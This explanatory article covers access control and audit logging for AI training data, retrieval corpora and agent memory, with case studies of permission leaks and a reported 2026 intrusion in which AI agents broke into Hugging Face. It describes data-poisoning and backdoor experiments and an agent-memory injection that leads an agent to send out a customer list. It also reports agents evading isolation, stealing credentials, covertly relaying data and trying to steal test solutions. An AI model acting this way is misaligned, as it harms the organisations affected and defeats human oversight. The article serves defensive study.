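# Controlling and Logging Who Can Write to AI Training Data, Retrieval Corpora and Agent Memory

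## What it means to control and record writes

Write control is the branch of computer security that deals with which people and programs may add, change or delete data, and with recording each change. It belongs to integrity, one of the field's three classic goals, alongside confidentiality (keeping secrets) and availability (keeping systems running). In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) define the integrity of an AI system as freedom from secret or unauthorized modifications that could compromise its behavior, and they count the training data as part of the system. They think integrity gets too little attention. Companies work hard to prevent outages because outages cost money immediately, and the research institute RAND has published a guide to defending AI models against theft, but they argue that nothing equivalent exists for tampering.

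Programmers specify what ordinary software does line by line, but a language model learns its behavior from examples and often uses documents and saved notes while it works. Somebody who can change that material can change the model's behavior without touching any code. Security researchers use the term "poisoning" for placing content in a data store so that the system using it misbehaves.

### The three stores

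A training dataset is the collection of examples from which a developer computes a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. For a large language model, most of the data is text that a crawler (a program that visits pages and saves copies) gathers from the public web, and people read little of it. Later stages of training use smaller datasets, often produced by employees or outside contractors. A write to a training dataset adds, changes or removes an example, and it has no effect until someone trains a model on the data. Training builds the effect into the parameters, so deleting the example afterwards doesn't change the finished model. To remove the effect, the developer has to train again from the start or train further on clean examples, which may not work.

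A retrieval corpus is the set of documents that a system searches when it answers, and the search index over them. It is often a company wiki or shared drive. Ordinary staff write to it, and so do connectors, which are programs that copy documents from one system into another. For example, an employee edits a wiki page about refunds, an indexing job picks up the new version that night, and the next morning the company's assistant quotes it to customers. The edit can affect answers for as long as the text stays in the index, which can be longer than it stays in the wiki if the job adds new pages promptly but rarely removes old ones.

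An AI agent is a model that takes actions, such as sending email or running commands, as well as answering questions. Its memory store holds notes that it saves in one session and reads in later ones. The agent itself is usually the writer, and *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) gives an example of how that can go wrong. While researching a task, an agent reads a web page containing an instruction to send the customer list to a certain address whenever backups come up. The agent saves a note paraphrasing the page. Weeks later, the user mentions backups during a different task, and the agent finds its note and sends out the customer list. Such a note looks normal while it is unused, and it stays in the store until somebody finds and deletes it.

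### Write permission, write paths and least privilege

Whoever wrote that web page had no account on the user's system and no rights over the memory store. Write permission is the right to add, change or delete entries in a store. A write path is any route by which content reaches a store, whether or not the person who supplied the content has write permission.

Suppose a company's support assistant searches a corpus of help articles. Every night, a program copies newly published articles from the help-center website into the corpus. It runs under a service account, an identity that belongs to a program rather than a person, named kb-sync. The quick way to set this up is to give kb-sync full rights over the company's storage, which holds both the corpus and the training dataset for next year's model. The job would work, but anyone who stole kb-sync's key could rewrite both.

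Least privilege is the principle that each person or program gets only the rights its task requires. Under this principle, kb-sync may read published articles and add new versions to one folder, but it may not delete anything or access the training dataset. A thief with the key can still do harm by planting false articles in that folder, but can't damage anything else.

Least privilege does not restrict the forty editors who can publish on the help-center website. None of them is on the corpus's access list, but anything they publish can be in the corpus by the next morning. The access list itself is also incomplete. Kenneth Biba's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (MITRE, 1977) describes how anyone who can modify the folder containing a file's access list can add a name to that list, and the same is true of every folder above it. An accurate count of the people with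 write permission therefore includes everyone who could grant it to themselves.

### Biba's levels of trust

Biba was writing for the US Air Force, which wanted a computer that people with different clearances could share. Military rules already governed who could read a secret. He noticed that those rules could not protect something like a database of interstate transportation routes, which many people need to read but hardly anyone should be able to change, because logistics programs rely on it in a national emergency. So he gave each file a separate integrity level based on the harm that sabotaging it would do, and each running program one based on how much its user is trusted. He called the programs subjects and the files objects.

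He also distinguished direct sabotage, where the attacker writes into the protected file, from indirect sabotage, where the attacker supplies data that a trusted program later uses. He compared the first to an assault with a knife and the second to poisoning somebody's food. Nearly every attack on a training dataset or a memory store is indirect.

The best known of his policies is strict integrity. Write il(x) for the integrity level of x. Then:

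- a subject s may write to an object o only if il(o) ≤ il(s);
- a subject s may read an object o only if il(s) ≤ il(o).

The write rule blocks direct sabotage, and the read rule blocks indirect sabotage, in which content reaches a higher file through a chain of programs. Suppose one program reads a first file and writes a second, another reads the second and writes a third, and so on. Each program can read only files at least as high as itself and write only files no higher than itself, so the last file in the chain cannot be higher than the first.

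Biba's low-water-mark policy keeps the write rule and relaxes the reading. A subject may read anything, but afterwards its level falls to the lower of the two:

il′(s) = min( il(s), il(o) )

Suppose kb-sync and its corpus are at level 3, and a public comment under a help article is at level 1. Under strict integrity, the operating system doesn't let kb-sync read the comment. Under the low-water mark, kb-sync can read it, but doing so drops kb-sync to level 1, and its next attempt to write to the corpus fails. Biba found this "rather disagreeable." A single read of lower-level data can leave a program unable to do its work until it is restarted.

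The MITRE report also describes looser policies. In the ring policy, levels stay fixed and a program may read anything, so the program itself has to check what it takes in. Many ingestion pipelines (the automated jobs that fetch, transform and load content into a store) work roughly this way, with a trusted job reading untrusted input through a filter. Another policy keeps a running "corruption level" for each file, the lowest level of any information that could have gone into it, but blocks nothing. Louck's integrity labels, which indicate how far the system may trust each of an agent's memories, descend from these ideas.

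If strict integrity is applied literally to AI training, with the public web rated low and the training dataset rated high, no program may carry text from the web to the dataset, so nobody can train on web text. If the dataset is rated low as well, the rule no longer protects it from anybody. Training on web text while protecting the dataset therefore requires a way to raise the trust in a piece of data, which the two rules do not provide.

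### Clark and Wilson's certified procedures

In 1987, David Clark, a computer scientist, and David Wilson, who worked at an accounting firm, proposed a way to do this in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*. They based it on bookkeeping. In a sensible firm, a clerk runs a procedure that posts a debit and its matching credit together, so the books stay balanced, and the clerk cannot edit the ledger directly.

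Each permission in their scheme is a triple of a user, a procedure and a set of data. In the help-center example, an editor named Ana may run the publishing procedure on refund articles but not on security articles, and she may not use any other program to change a refund article in the corpus. An ordinary access list would pair Ana with the file without limiting what she does to it.

Someone has to certify that each procedure, given valid data, always produces valid data. A procedure that accepts input from outside the system, such as typing at a keyboard, must either turn each possible input into valid data or reject it. This lets untrusted data become trusted, which strict integrity does not allow. The rule is harder to apply to language models than to ledgers, because a ledger can be tested for validity by checking that its columns agree, and there is no comparable test for a web page.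 A filter can check a page's language and length and whether it is a duplicate, but a page that passes all these checks can still be poisoned.

Clark and Wilson added separation of duty, which splits an operation so that nobody can complete a fraud alone. When a firm buys something, one employee authorizes the order, another records that the goods arrived, a third records the invoice and a fourth authorizes the payment. By the same reasoning, a person who certifies a procedure may not run it. The nearest modern equivalent for AI stores is multi-party authorization, which requires two or more people to approve a change before it takes effect. Clark and Wilson also require every procedure to write to a log that nobody can alter, in enough detail for an auditor to reconstruct what happened.

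### The confused deputy

Certified procedures and integrity levels both depend on correctly identifying whose wishes a program is carrying out. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells what Hardy called a nearly true story of this going wrong at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, the program that translates source code into something a machine can run, collected usage statistics in a file in its own directory. The operators therefore gave the compiler a license to write to files in that directory, which also held the company's billing file.

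Users could choose a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user chose the billing file. The user didn't have permission to write to that file but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the write and the billing information was lost.

Hardy argues that no line of the compiler was wrong when its programmers wrote it. The compiler had authority from two sources, its own license and the user's rights, but could not specify which one it was using for a given write. Tymshare first added a system call to switch between the two, but some applications soon turned out to need more than two. Hardy preferred to use a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants access to it. A user who wants debugging output gives the compiler a capability for one of their own files. They cannot give it a capability for the billing file because they never had one.

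A confused deputy is a program that uses its own authority to carry out the wish of someone who lacks that authority. The agent in Louck's example and kb-sync both fit this description. Hardy's remedy is more limited here than in the Tymshare case, because the Tymshare user chose where the compiler wrote, while an outsider who gets text into a retrieval corpus usually chooses what the program writes to the destination its operators intended. A capability for a single folder would keep kb-sync from writing to the training dataset, but a false refund policy could still enter the corpus, since filling that folder is the program's whole job. To deal with false text, the operators need to know where it came from.

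### What a write log can prove

Provenance is the record of where an entry came from and what happened to it on the way. It is easiest to collect at the time of the write. A useful log entry for one article in the help-center example would look something like this.

| Field | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | kb-sync, for editor Ana R. | Finding the person behind the service account |
| Time | March 2, 02:14 UTC | Matching the write to a login, a stolen key or a training run |
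| Source | Help-center article 311, version 8 | Finding other entries from the same place |
| Digest before | 9f3a… | Spotting a change that bypassed the log |
| Digest after | c04e… | Checking today's file against the approved one |
| Approving party | Editor Tom K. | Confirming that a second person signed off |

The second half of the identity line is easy to lose. If kb-sync logs only its own name, the log lists the same author for every article in the corpus and is nearly useless for finding a culprit.

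A digest is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces 64 characters for a file of any length, and changing one comma produces a completely different digest. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 digest, so a match is very strong evidence that the file is identical to the one fingerprinted earlier. If last night's "after" digest differs from tonight's "before" digest, somebody changed the file through a path that the log does not cover.

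A matching digest is evidence only that the file has not changed since the digest was recorded. A file that was already poisoned at that point will still match. The digest also does not identify who made the file. An intruder who can replace both the file and its stored digest can make the two match, so digests should be kept where the store's writers cannot reach them.

The same technique protects the log. An append-only log is a record to which a program can add entries but in which nobody can alter or remove old ones, and one way to enforce this, which Louck uses for agent memory, is a hash chain. Each entry includes the digest of the one before it. If somebody edits entry 40, its digest no longer matches the copy in entry 41, and the tampering shows. The cost is one extra computation per entry. (Merkle trees, which combine many digests into one, and signed statements about each processing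 step extend the method to whole pipelines.)

A hash chain has limits too. An intruder with full control of the log can change an entry and recompute every digest after it, or delete the last few entries, and the tampering can't be detected unless a copy of the latest digest is kept elsewhere. The chain also doesn't record writes that bypass the logging program, and it doesn't show whether a statement was false when it was first logged.

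Logging also prevents nothing on its own, but it preserves evidence that is hard to get later. Banerjee and Aarne explain that security tools can flag changes to a program's code, whereas poisoned examples become part of what a model has learned and leave no obvious trace there. They call for strict access controls and tamper-proof logging around the systems that build AI models, along with auditable records of which data a developer used and where it came from. A developer who discovers one poisoned page can then look up what else came from that source and which models trained on it.

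### Why a few writes matter

Training datasets run to hundreds of billions of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Earlier experiments modeled an attacker who controls a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1 percent, so the amount of poison had to grow with the dataset. They left open the possibility that a large dataset gives some protection by diluting a handful of bad pages.

In October 2025, a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published evidence against it in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio that earlier work had found to make good use of computing power, so the largest model was trained on over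 twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, and repeated every setup three times, for a total of 72 models.

The poisoned documents were meant to create a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when a trigger is present. Each one began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. A model with this backdoor writes normally until the trigger appears, then produces gibberish. The team tested for this on 300 prompts, with and without the trigger, by measuring perplexity, which is high when text is improbable. They considered text visibly broken if perplexity rose by more than 50.

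The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, all the models ended with a rise of more than 200. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents come to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 percent of its training data. Contrary to what dilution would predict, Anthropic's charts of the 250-document runs show that the attack took effect last in the 600-million-parameter model, which finished around 240, while the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models reached 400 to 500.

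Souly and colleagues also took a half-trained 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German when it saw a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again predicted the attack's success much better than their share of the training data did. They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later and smaller round of training that shapes a model's behavior. There they planted a trigger that made a model comply with harmful requests, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly weakened the attack.

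However, producing gibberish is among the simplest backdoor behaviors, and the pretraining experiments did not test whether it would survive the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Extra training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, which is small by commercial standards, and Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behavior. Banerjee and Aarne take the result to suggest that a small number of samples can poison models "of any size," but an experiment that stopped at 13 billion parameters cannot support that claim.

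In an October 2026 follow-up, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues tested whether poisoning survives later training. They poisoned only the first stage of training and kept all the later stages clean, producing agents that type commands on a user's computer. The trigger, a file path containing a particular company's name, was meant to make the agent download and run a script from the attacker's website. The most effective poison was ordinary-looking technical documents, such as a note describing a software change, that presented the false rule as routine.

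With poison at 0.1 percent of the data, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7 percent of the test prompts. The rate was 51.9 percent at 1.7 billion parameters and 13.1 percent at 0.6 billion. Counting any hit in 32 tries favors the attacker, though the researchers argue that an agent in real use will meet the trigger many times. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols, the largest agent's rate was only 10.5 percent. Models without the poison never issued the command. General benchmarks did not reveal the poison. After the first stage, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 percent and the clean one 58.3.

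But 0.1 percent of that dataset is about 100 million tokens, roughly 240 times as many as the 250 documents contained. At a rate of 0.0005 percent, the attack still had some success on the largest model, in a single training run. Hu and colleagues therefore have good evidence that a harmful backdoor can last through clean training, but their main result is little evidence on whether 250 documents could plant one.

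Backdoors do not always survive later training. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers planted a backdoor during fine-tuning that worked more than 90 percent of the time when 2 percent of the examples were poisoned. A clean round of preference training, which teaches a model to favor the better of two answers, then disabled it. The same kind of training left Hu and colleagues' backdoor essentially unchanged. The two experiments differ in the stage at which the poison was added and the behavior it taught, and it is hard to say which difference explains the gap.

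A developer watching a model's overall quality would presumably notice a large contamination of its training data but miss one of a few hundred documents. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) studied poisoning that makes a model generally worse, without a trigger, and found that the damage grows roughly as a power of the poisoned share of the data.

Poisoning a retrieval corpus takes even fewer writes than poisoning training data, because the poisoned text doesn't have to survive training. According to the survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), the PoisonedRAG attack succeeded more than 90 percent of the time with five malicious documents per targeted question. An attacker would need many more documents to corrupt the answers to a thousand questions, but only a few to corrupt answers about a single refund policy.

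Anthropic thinks the attacker's main difficulty is getting chosen text into the dataset, not the number of documents. An attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could always make that page longer.

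## Microsoft's storage link and Scale AI's shared documents

An attacker can easily put content of their choice into a store if its owner mistakenly gives strangers write permission. Microsoft made this mistake and did not correct it for almost three years. Its AI research division offered free image-recognition models through robust-models-transfer, a public repository on the code-sharing site GitHub. The repository's instructions included a download link to the model files, which were in Azure, Microsoft's cloud storage service.

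*38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*, by the cloud security company Wiz, gives the dates. The link first appeared in the repository on July 20, 2020, with an expiry date of October 5, 2021. On October 6, 2021, somebody extended it to October 6, 2051. The link should have led only to the models, but it gave "full control" of the entire storage account instead of read-only access. Wiz's researchers found it while scanning the internet for misconfigured storage and told Microsoft on June 22, 2023. Microsoft disabled the link two days later and put a new one in the repository on July 7. Both companies published accounts of the incident on September 18.

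Microsoft (2023) acknowledged that one of its own scanners had also flagged the link. The scanner repeatedly checks the full history of the company's public repositories for leaked credentials, but the finding was wrongly marked as a false positive. Microsoft says it has fixed the cause but does not explain what it was. GitHub also scans all public code, using a Microsoft rule that looked for links to sensitive content such as disk images and private keys. Microsoft has since widened the rule to cover links that last too long or grant too much access.

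Wider rules catch more bad links but also raise more false alarms, and GitHub's *Making secret scanning more trustworthy* explains that people trust real alerts less when there are too many false ones. GitHub now uses a language model to check findings in context.

### Reading the files and overwriting them

Most people heard about the incident as a leak, through headlines such as Computer Weekly's *38TB Microsoft data leak highlights risks of oversharing* (2023). The storage account held 38 terabytes of private files, including backups of two employees' computers. Wiz found that the backups contained passwords, secret keys and over 30,000 internal chat messages from 359 employees. Microsoft says the link exposed no customer data.

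The permission to overwrite files received less attention, although it could have harmed people outside Microsoft. Microsoft's GitHub repository had instructions for downloading a model file and loading it with a script. According to Wiz, the file format relied on pickle, Python's method for saving objects, which can run code as it loads a file. An attacker could have downloaded a model, added malicious code and uploaded the result under the same name. Anyone who then followed Microsoft's instructions would have run the attacker's code on their own computer. The repository's change history would not have shown the attack, because the attacker would not have needed to change anything in the repository.

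Wiz describes the shared files as training data in one place and as models in another. Anyone with full control over the account could have changed either. An attacker who altered a few hundred training examples would have been harder to catch than one who planted code.

Neither company reports that anyone altered a file. Shir Tamari, one of the Wiz researchers, told TechTarget that practically anyone could have found and exploited the link. Microsoft describes the incident only as an exposure of information. It does not mention that the link allowed files to be overwritten, or say whether it compared the models with clean copies, so its assurance that customers faced no risk is weak evidence that a model downloaded in 2022 was unaltered.

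### How a link can carry permission

The Microsoft link ended in a shared access signature, or SAS token, which is a string of settings followed by a signature. The settings answer three questions:

- Which paths does the link cover? It can be one file, a container (Azure's top-level folder) or a whole storage account.
- Which operations does it allow? Reading, writing, listing and deleting are separate permissions.
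- Until when does it work? There is a required expiry time and usually a start time.

Optional settings can limit the link to certain network addresses or to encrypted connections. The signature prevents people from editing any of this. As Microsoft's *Create a user delegation SAS* describes, whoever creates a token computes

signature = HMAC-SHA256(key, settings)

where HMAC is a way of making a digest from a message and a secret key together. When a request arrives, Azure computes the signature again and compares the two. If a user changes "read" to "read and write" in the link, the signatures no longer match and the request fails.

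Microsoft's *Delegate access by using a shared access signature* explains that a client can gain access with the link alone, so Azure does not need to identify who sent the request. This makes it easy to share files with people who have no Azure account, and it makes the link a capability in Hardy's sense. But a capability for a whole account gives none of the protection Hardy wanted, and when the capability is a web address, anyone who can copy it can use it.

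Microsoft's researchers used an account SAS, a type of token signed with the storage account's main key. The person making one sets its options in a browser, which downloads the key and computes the signature on that person's machine. Wiz points out that Azure therefore has no event to log and no list of the tokens in circulation. The account looks private to an administrator who inspects it. Microsoft's *Create a service SAS for a blob with .NET* explains that the creator of another type of token signed with the same key needs either the key or permission to look it up. As with Biba's folders, everyone with either counts as a possible writer.

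Azure can log the use of a token, but the owner has to turn this on for each storage account. Tenable's *3.13 Ensure Storage logging is Enabled for Blob Service*, a page from a security checklist, warns that logging can be expensive and that Azure records requests only on a "best-effort basis," so some may be missing. Cost is a reasonable concern when logging every download of a popular model, but much less so when logging writes, which are rare. Microsoft puts reads, writes and deletions in separate log categories, so an owner can log writes and deletions without logging reads. The log wouldn't identify an attacker who used a public link, because every visitor presents the same token, but it would show that a write took place. Neither Wiz nor Microsoft mentions whether logging was on during the three years in question.

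To cancel an account SAS, the owner has to replace the account key, which also disables every other token signed with it. After the incident, Microsoft recommended attaching tokens to a stored access policy, a rule on the server that the owner can change or remove to cancel a group of tokens. However, according to Microsoft's documentation, an account SAS does not support these policies, so the researchers would have needed a different type of token to follow that advice.

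Microsoft made the same mistake with PC Manager, one of its utility programs. Trend Micro's *ZDI-23-1527 and ZDI-23-1528* describes overly permissive SAS tokens that could have let an attacker replace the program's official releases with malware.

### A corrected design

A lab that wants to publish models and the dataset behind them can first create a storage account that holds nothing else, as Wiz recommends, so that a misconfigured link can't expose anyone's backups.

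Only the service account model-publisher has a role that permits writing, and the role covers a single container. To release a file, researchers submit it to a publishing job that runs under this service account. The lab also removes everyone's permission to look up the storage account key, then replaces the key. Replacing the key disables tokens signed with the old one, and removing the permission stops people from getting the new key to sign more. An administrator who can restore the permission still counts as a possible writer.

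The public needs only to read. Microsoft advises an expiry of one hour or less for every SAS link, but a one-hour link in a repository's instructions would stop working before most people saw it. The lab therefore publishes the permanent address of a download page, which carries no permission of its own. When a visitor chooses a file, a program named model-download creates a fresh link with settings like these:

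- resource: one file
- permissions: read
- start: March 2, 09:00 UTC
- expiry: March 2, 10:00 UTC

The program makes a user delegation SAS, a type of token that relies on the program's own identity instead of the account key. Microsoft explains that whoever holds such a link gets only the permissions that appear both in the link and in the role of the identity behind it. If model-download has a read-only role and a bug adds "write" to its links, visitors can still only read:

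{read} ∩ {read, write} = {read}

In the 2020 incident, one person's error in the settings was enough to expose the account to writes. Here, someone would also have to set the program's role incorrectly.

The lab logs every write and deletion and sends the log to a place where model-publisher cannot change it. The publishing job keeps its own list of approved releases with the digest of each file, and a daily check compares the log with this list. Any write that has no matching release, or that was made under an identity other than model-publisher, warrants immediate investigation. Because Azure may fail to log some requests, a second job recomputes the files' digests and compares them with those on the approved list.

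| | Microsoft's link | Corrected design |
|---|---|---|
| Paths | Whole storage account | One file |
| Operations | Full control | Read |
| Expiry | October 2051 | One hour after the request |
| Signed with | Account key | Key tied to model-download |
| To cancel it | Replace the account key | Wait an hour or remove the program's role |

A one-hour limit matters most when another setting is wrong, because it cuts three years of exposure to an hour. It adds little protection to a read-only link to files that anyone may download. Azure can now enforce a limit too. Microsoft's *Configure an expiration policy for shared access signatures* describes a rule that compares the time between a token's start and expiry with a maximum set by the owner. A thirty-year token would exceed any sensible maximum. By default, though, Azure still allows requests made with such a token, and records the violation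 only if logging is on. It doesn't refuse them unless the owner selects "Block".

The design requires a program that somebody has to maintain, whereas pasting a link into a page takes a minute. The design also doesn't help if an intruder takes over model-publisher, although immutable storage would limit the damage by preventing even authorized writers from overwriting a file.

### Scale AI's shared documents

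Document-sharing services offer the same kind of link with fewer settings. A Google Docs user can let anyone with the link view, comment on or edit a file. Scale AI, which hires contractors to write and label training data, used such links to run projects for its customers.

Ticong (2025), in *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, summarized an investigation by Business Insider, whose reporters had read thousands of pages in 85 of these documents. Anyone with the link could open them, and some were editable. The material varied by customer:

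- For Google, there were at least seven confidential manuals. They described weaknesses of its chatbot Bard, such as trouble with complex questions, and told contractors how to address them.
- For Meta, there were labeled audio clips for training a chatbot to speak, along with standards for how expressive the speech should be.
- For xAI, there were details of at least ten projects, including one with 700 prompts meant to improve the model's conversation.

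Other files concerned the contractors themselves. Spreadsheets listed their personal email addresses next to labels such as "high quality" and "cheating."

Some of this material, such as the audio clips, was training data, but most of it was used to produce training data. An editable manual is still a write path to the dataset, because contractors follow it when they create the data. Suppose a manual tells contractors to give a low rating to any answer that invents a source, and an outsider changes the rule so that it applies only to scientific sources. Contractors who follow the new version would then give good ratings to invented legal citations, and a model trained on those ratings would learn to produce them. Biba would have called this indirect sabotage, since the outsider never touches the dataset. The dataset's access log would list only contractors doing their jobs properly.

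Ticong reports no altered training data or malicious edits to documents, and she doesn't specify which project files were editable. Contractors said outsiders could edit some of the files about workers, and a change there might have led to someone losing a job without affecting a model. The evidence therefore points to a serious lapse in confidentiality and a plausible route to poisoning, but it doesn't establish that an outsider could have edited the manuals or the audio labels.

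Google Docs keeps a version history, which would help an investigator find changed text. But when anyone with the link can edit, people who haven't signed in appear in that history as anonymous, so the investigator may not be able to tell who made a change.

Scale AI told Business Insider that it was investigating and had disabled all users' ability to share documents publicly from the systems it manages. This is a stronger measure than asking employees to be careful, because it doesn't depend on each of them choosing the right setting for every file. It also slows work, because a company with thousands of contractors, many of them using personal email accounts, now has to add people to documents by name and remove them when they leave. Open links were presumably attractive because they avoided that chore.

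### Leaked Hugging Face tokens

Some leaked credentials identify their owner rather than the person using them. Programs log in to Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models and datasets, with an API token, a string that gives them some or all of a user's rights. Programmers sometimes leave these tokens in code they publish.

*+1500 HuggingFace API Tokens were exposed* (Lanyado, 2023) describes a search of GitHub and Hugging Face for exposed Hugging Face API tokens, which Lanyado carried out for the security company Lasso. GitHub showed only the first 100 of about 2,400 results, so he repeated the search with every possible pair of letters at the start of the token until each list was short enough to read in full. He then submitted each token to a Hugging Face service that reports whether the token is valid, who owns it and what it permits.

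He found 1,681 valid tokens, which gave access to the accounts of 723 organizations. Of these, 655 had write permission, and 77 of those could write to an organization's repositories. Some gave full access to the organizations behind Meta's Llama 2, EleutherAI's Pythia and BigScience's Bloom, three widely used families of language models. To demonstrate this access, Lasso created an empty model repository named "test" in Meta's account. The tokens also gave write access to 14 datasets, with monthly downloads in the tens or hundreds of thousands.

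TechTarget's *Exposed Hugging Face API tokens jeopardized GenAI models* attributes the 655 tokens to organizations, but Lanyado wrote that they belonged to users. His wording seems to mean that the other 578 could write only to their owners' personal repositories. The 723 organizations include those whose files Lasso could read but not change. SecurityWeek repeats Lasso's figures and wording, so its article is not an independent count. But Hugging Face told TechTarget that it had revoked all the exposed tokens, which supports the basic finding.

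For training data, the 14 datasets matter most. Developers usually trust the account that publishes a popular dataset, and a thief with the owner's token could add a few hundred examples under the owner's name. Hugging Face keeps a history of changes to each dataset, but it would attribute the thief's change to the owner. Logs that record identity are reliable only if owners protect their tokens. Lanyado does not report that anyone tampered with the datasets.

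He also complained that Hugging Face was doing nothing to protect users whose tokens had leaked. Vumetric's *Exposed Hugging Face API tokens offered full access to Meta's Llama 2* (2023) disputes this because Hugging Face already ran a tool that alerted users to exposed tokens. But a token keeps working until its owner responds to the alert. Lanyado recommended revoking exposed tokens automatically instead, as GitHub already did for some of its own tokens when they appeared in public code.

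Lasso's team also found a weakness in an older kind of token that belonged to a whole organization. Hugging Face had announced the retirement of these tokens, and its Python library did not accept them for login. But the library runs on the user's computer, so the researchers edited its login function and used an old token to download a private Microsoft model. Their attempts to write with these tokens failed. Hugging Face then blocked the tokens from reading as well.

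## The 2026 Hugging Face intrusion and the check for altered data

Hugging Face revoked the tokens that Lanyado found in 2023, but its users kept leaking new ones. In July 2026, AI agents used some of these to help break into the company's own systems. They got in by uploading a dataset that the company's processing pipeline executed. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which had switched off some of its models' safeguards to test how well they could attack software. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions instead of solving it. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* reconstructs 17,613 of their actions between July 9 and July 13.

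For part of that time, the agents had write access as well as read access. Anyone who has since trained a model on a Hugging Face dataset has reason to ask how the company can show that nobody altered the dataset.

### Uploads that a privileged job processes

Anyone with an account can publish a dataset on Hugging Face. Automated workers then open the files, partly to produce the preview of the first few rows that visitors see. The uploader can write only to their own repository, but the worker that opened the agents' dataset ran inside Hugging Face's production environment and had credentials for other services.

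Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026) says the malicious dataset used two weaknesses in the pipeline to run code on a worker. OpenAI says in its August 26 incident report that the agents ran code on 41 workers and took under 13 hours to go from controlling one worker to having administrative access across several clusters, which are groups of machines that run a company's services.

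The worker was a confused deputy like kb-sync, but a more dangerous one, because the agents controlled what it did. Somebody who plants a false refund policy controls only what kb-sync copies. Limiting the worker's authority, as Hardy wanted, would therefore have helped much more than limiting kb-sync's.

A host can do that by giving uploading and processing separate roles. Suppose a student uploads recordings of birdsong to a repository. The student's role may add files to that repository only. The worker that processes the recordings has a role that may read the same repository and write one preview file. It has no other credentials and no connection to the internal network. The host destroys the worker afterwards and starts a new one for the next dataset. If the worker mistakenly runs code in the student's files, that code can read the student's own recordings and ruin their preview.

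This resembles Biba's low-water-mark policy, but the restarts that he disliked matter much less for a worker that handles one dataset and then disappears.

The separation has drawbacks. Starting a worker for every upload takes time, and some datasets in unusual formats need their own loading code. Isolation can also fail, as it did when OpenAI's agents reached the internet through an unknown flaw in one of the few services available from inside their test environment. A poisoned dataset that contains no code would pass through the new design as easily as through the old one.

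Hugging Face says it closed both weaknesses, rebuilt the compromised machines and tightened the rules on what may run in its clusters. Closing the weaknesses stops the agents' method from working again, but separate roles would also limit the damage from weaknesses nobody has found yet. In SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says dataset pipelines get almost no security scrutiny because companies treat them as plumbing. That is one consultant's impression, but it fits well with the fact that Hugging Face's preview worker had a route to the company's other systems.

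### What the agents could write to

Nobody disputes that the agents obtained write access. According to OpenAI, on July 10 one of them found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset, confirmed that the accounts could write to Hugging Face, and passed the credentials to other agents. It sent them through a shared cache of software packages, which OpenAI's isolated agents could all write to and used to exchange messages.

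The agents then published their own datasets and used public repositories to store stolen files and relay commands. One agent took a private 16-megabyte archive of test material, encrypted it, split it into five parts and uploaded them to a public dataset. On July 13, agents changed a private repository of Hugging Face's source code and opened a draft pull request (a proposal to merge a change into the main version). The change never reached the main version or a release.

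On July 16, Hugging Face said it had found "no evidence of tampering with public, user-facing models, datasets, or Spaces" (small web applications that users host on the site). Presumably this means that the agents didn't alter material other people had published, since they did write to at least one public dataset. OpenAI says they "repurposed" one public dataset repository to hold stolen data, but it is unclear from that word whether the repository already contained somebody else's work.

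The finding about source code is also easy to overstate. Dubach reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face found no unauthorized commit, workflow change, container image or package that shipped. (A commit is a saved set of changes, and a container image is a program packaged with everything it needs to run.) OpenAI's account of the July 13 change is consistent with this finding only because of the words "that shipped." Dubach recommends describing access, modification and publication in separate sentences, because readers can easily take a denial of one as a denial of all three.

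The agents obtained write access, and Hugging Face found no tampering with public models or datasets. That finding rules out tampering only to the extent that the company's records would have revealed it.

### What each record can rule out

Hugging Face keeps every model and dataset in a Git repository. Git is a version-control system in which each commit includes a name, a date and the digest of the previous commit, so the history works like the hash chain described earlier. Changing a file in the ordinary way creates a commit. If a dataset has no commits during the intrusion, and its history matches a copy made beforehand, nobody changed it that way.

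The copy matters because a person with write permission can replace a repository's history with a shorter or different one. For a large file, the repository typically holds only a digest, and the file itself is in cloud storage. An intruder who can write to that storage could replace the file without making a commit, although the replacement would not match the digest. OpenAI reports that agents obtained a working cloud-storage credential from a worker. A careful investigator would therefore recompute the digests of the stored files as well as read the commits.

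Commit history is least reliable when someone commits with stolen credentials, like the 14 the agents found, because only the credentials' owner can say which commits under their name are genuine.

The histories let outsiders confirm part of the account. In SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, researchers describe two public repositories that the agents used for storage. The researchers listed 544 files and other objects and retrieved 510 of them, including the agents' tools and configuration files from Hugging Face's clusters. The uploads span 8 hours and 36 minutes of a campaign that lasted about 108 hours. This is good independent evidence of what the agents put in those two repositories, but it can't show that they didn't alter other people's repositories.

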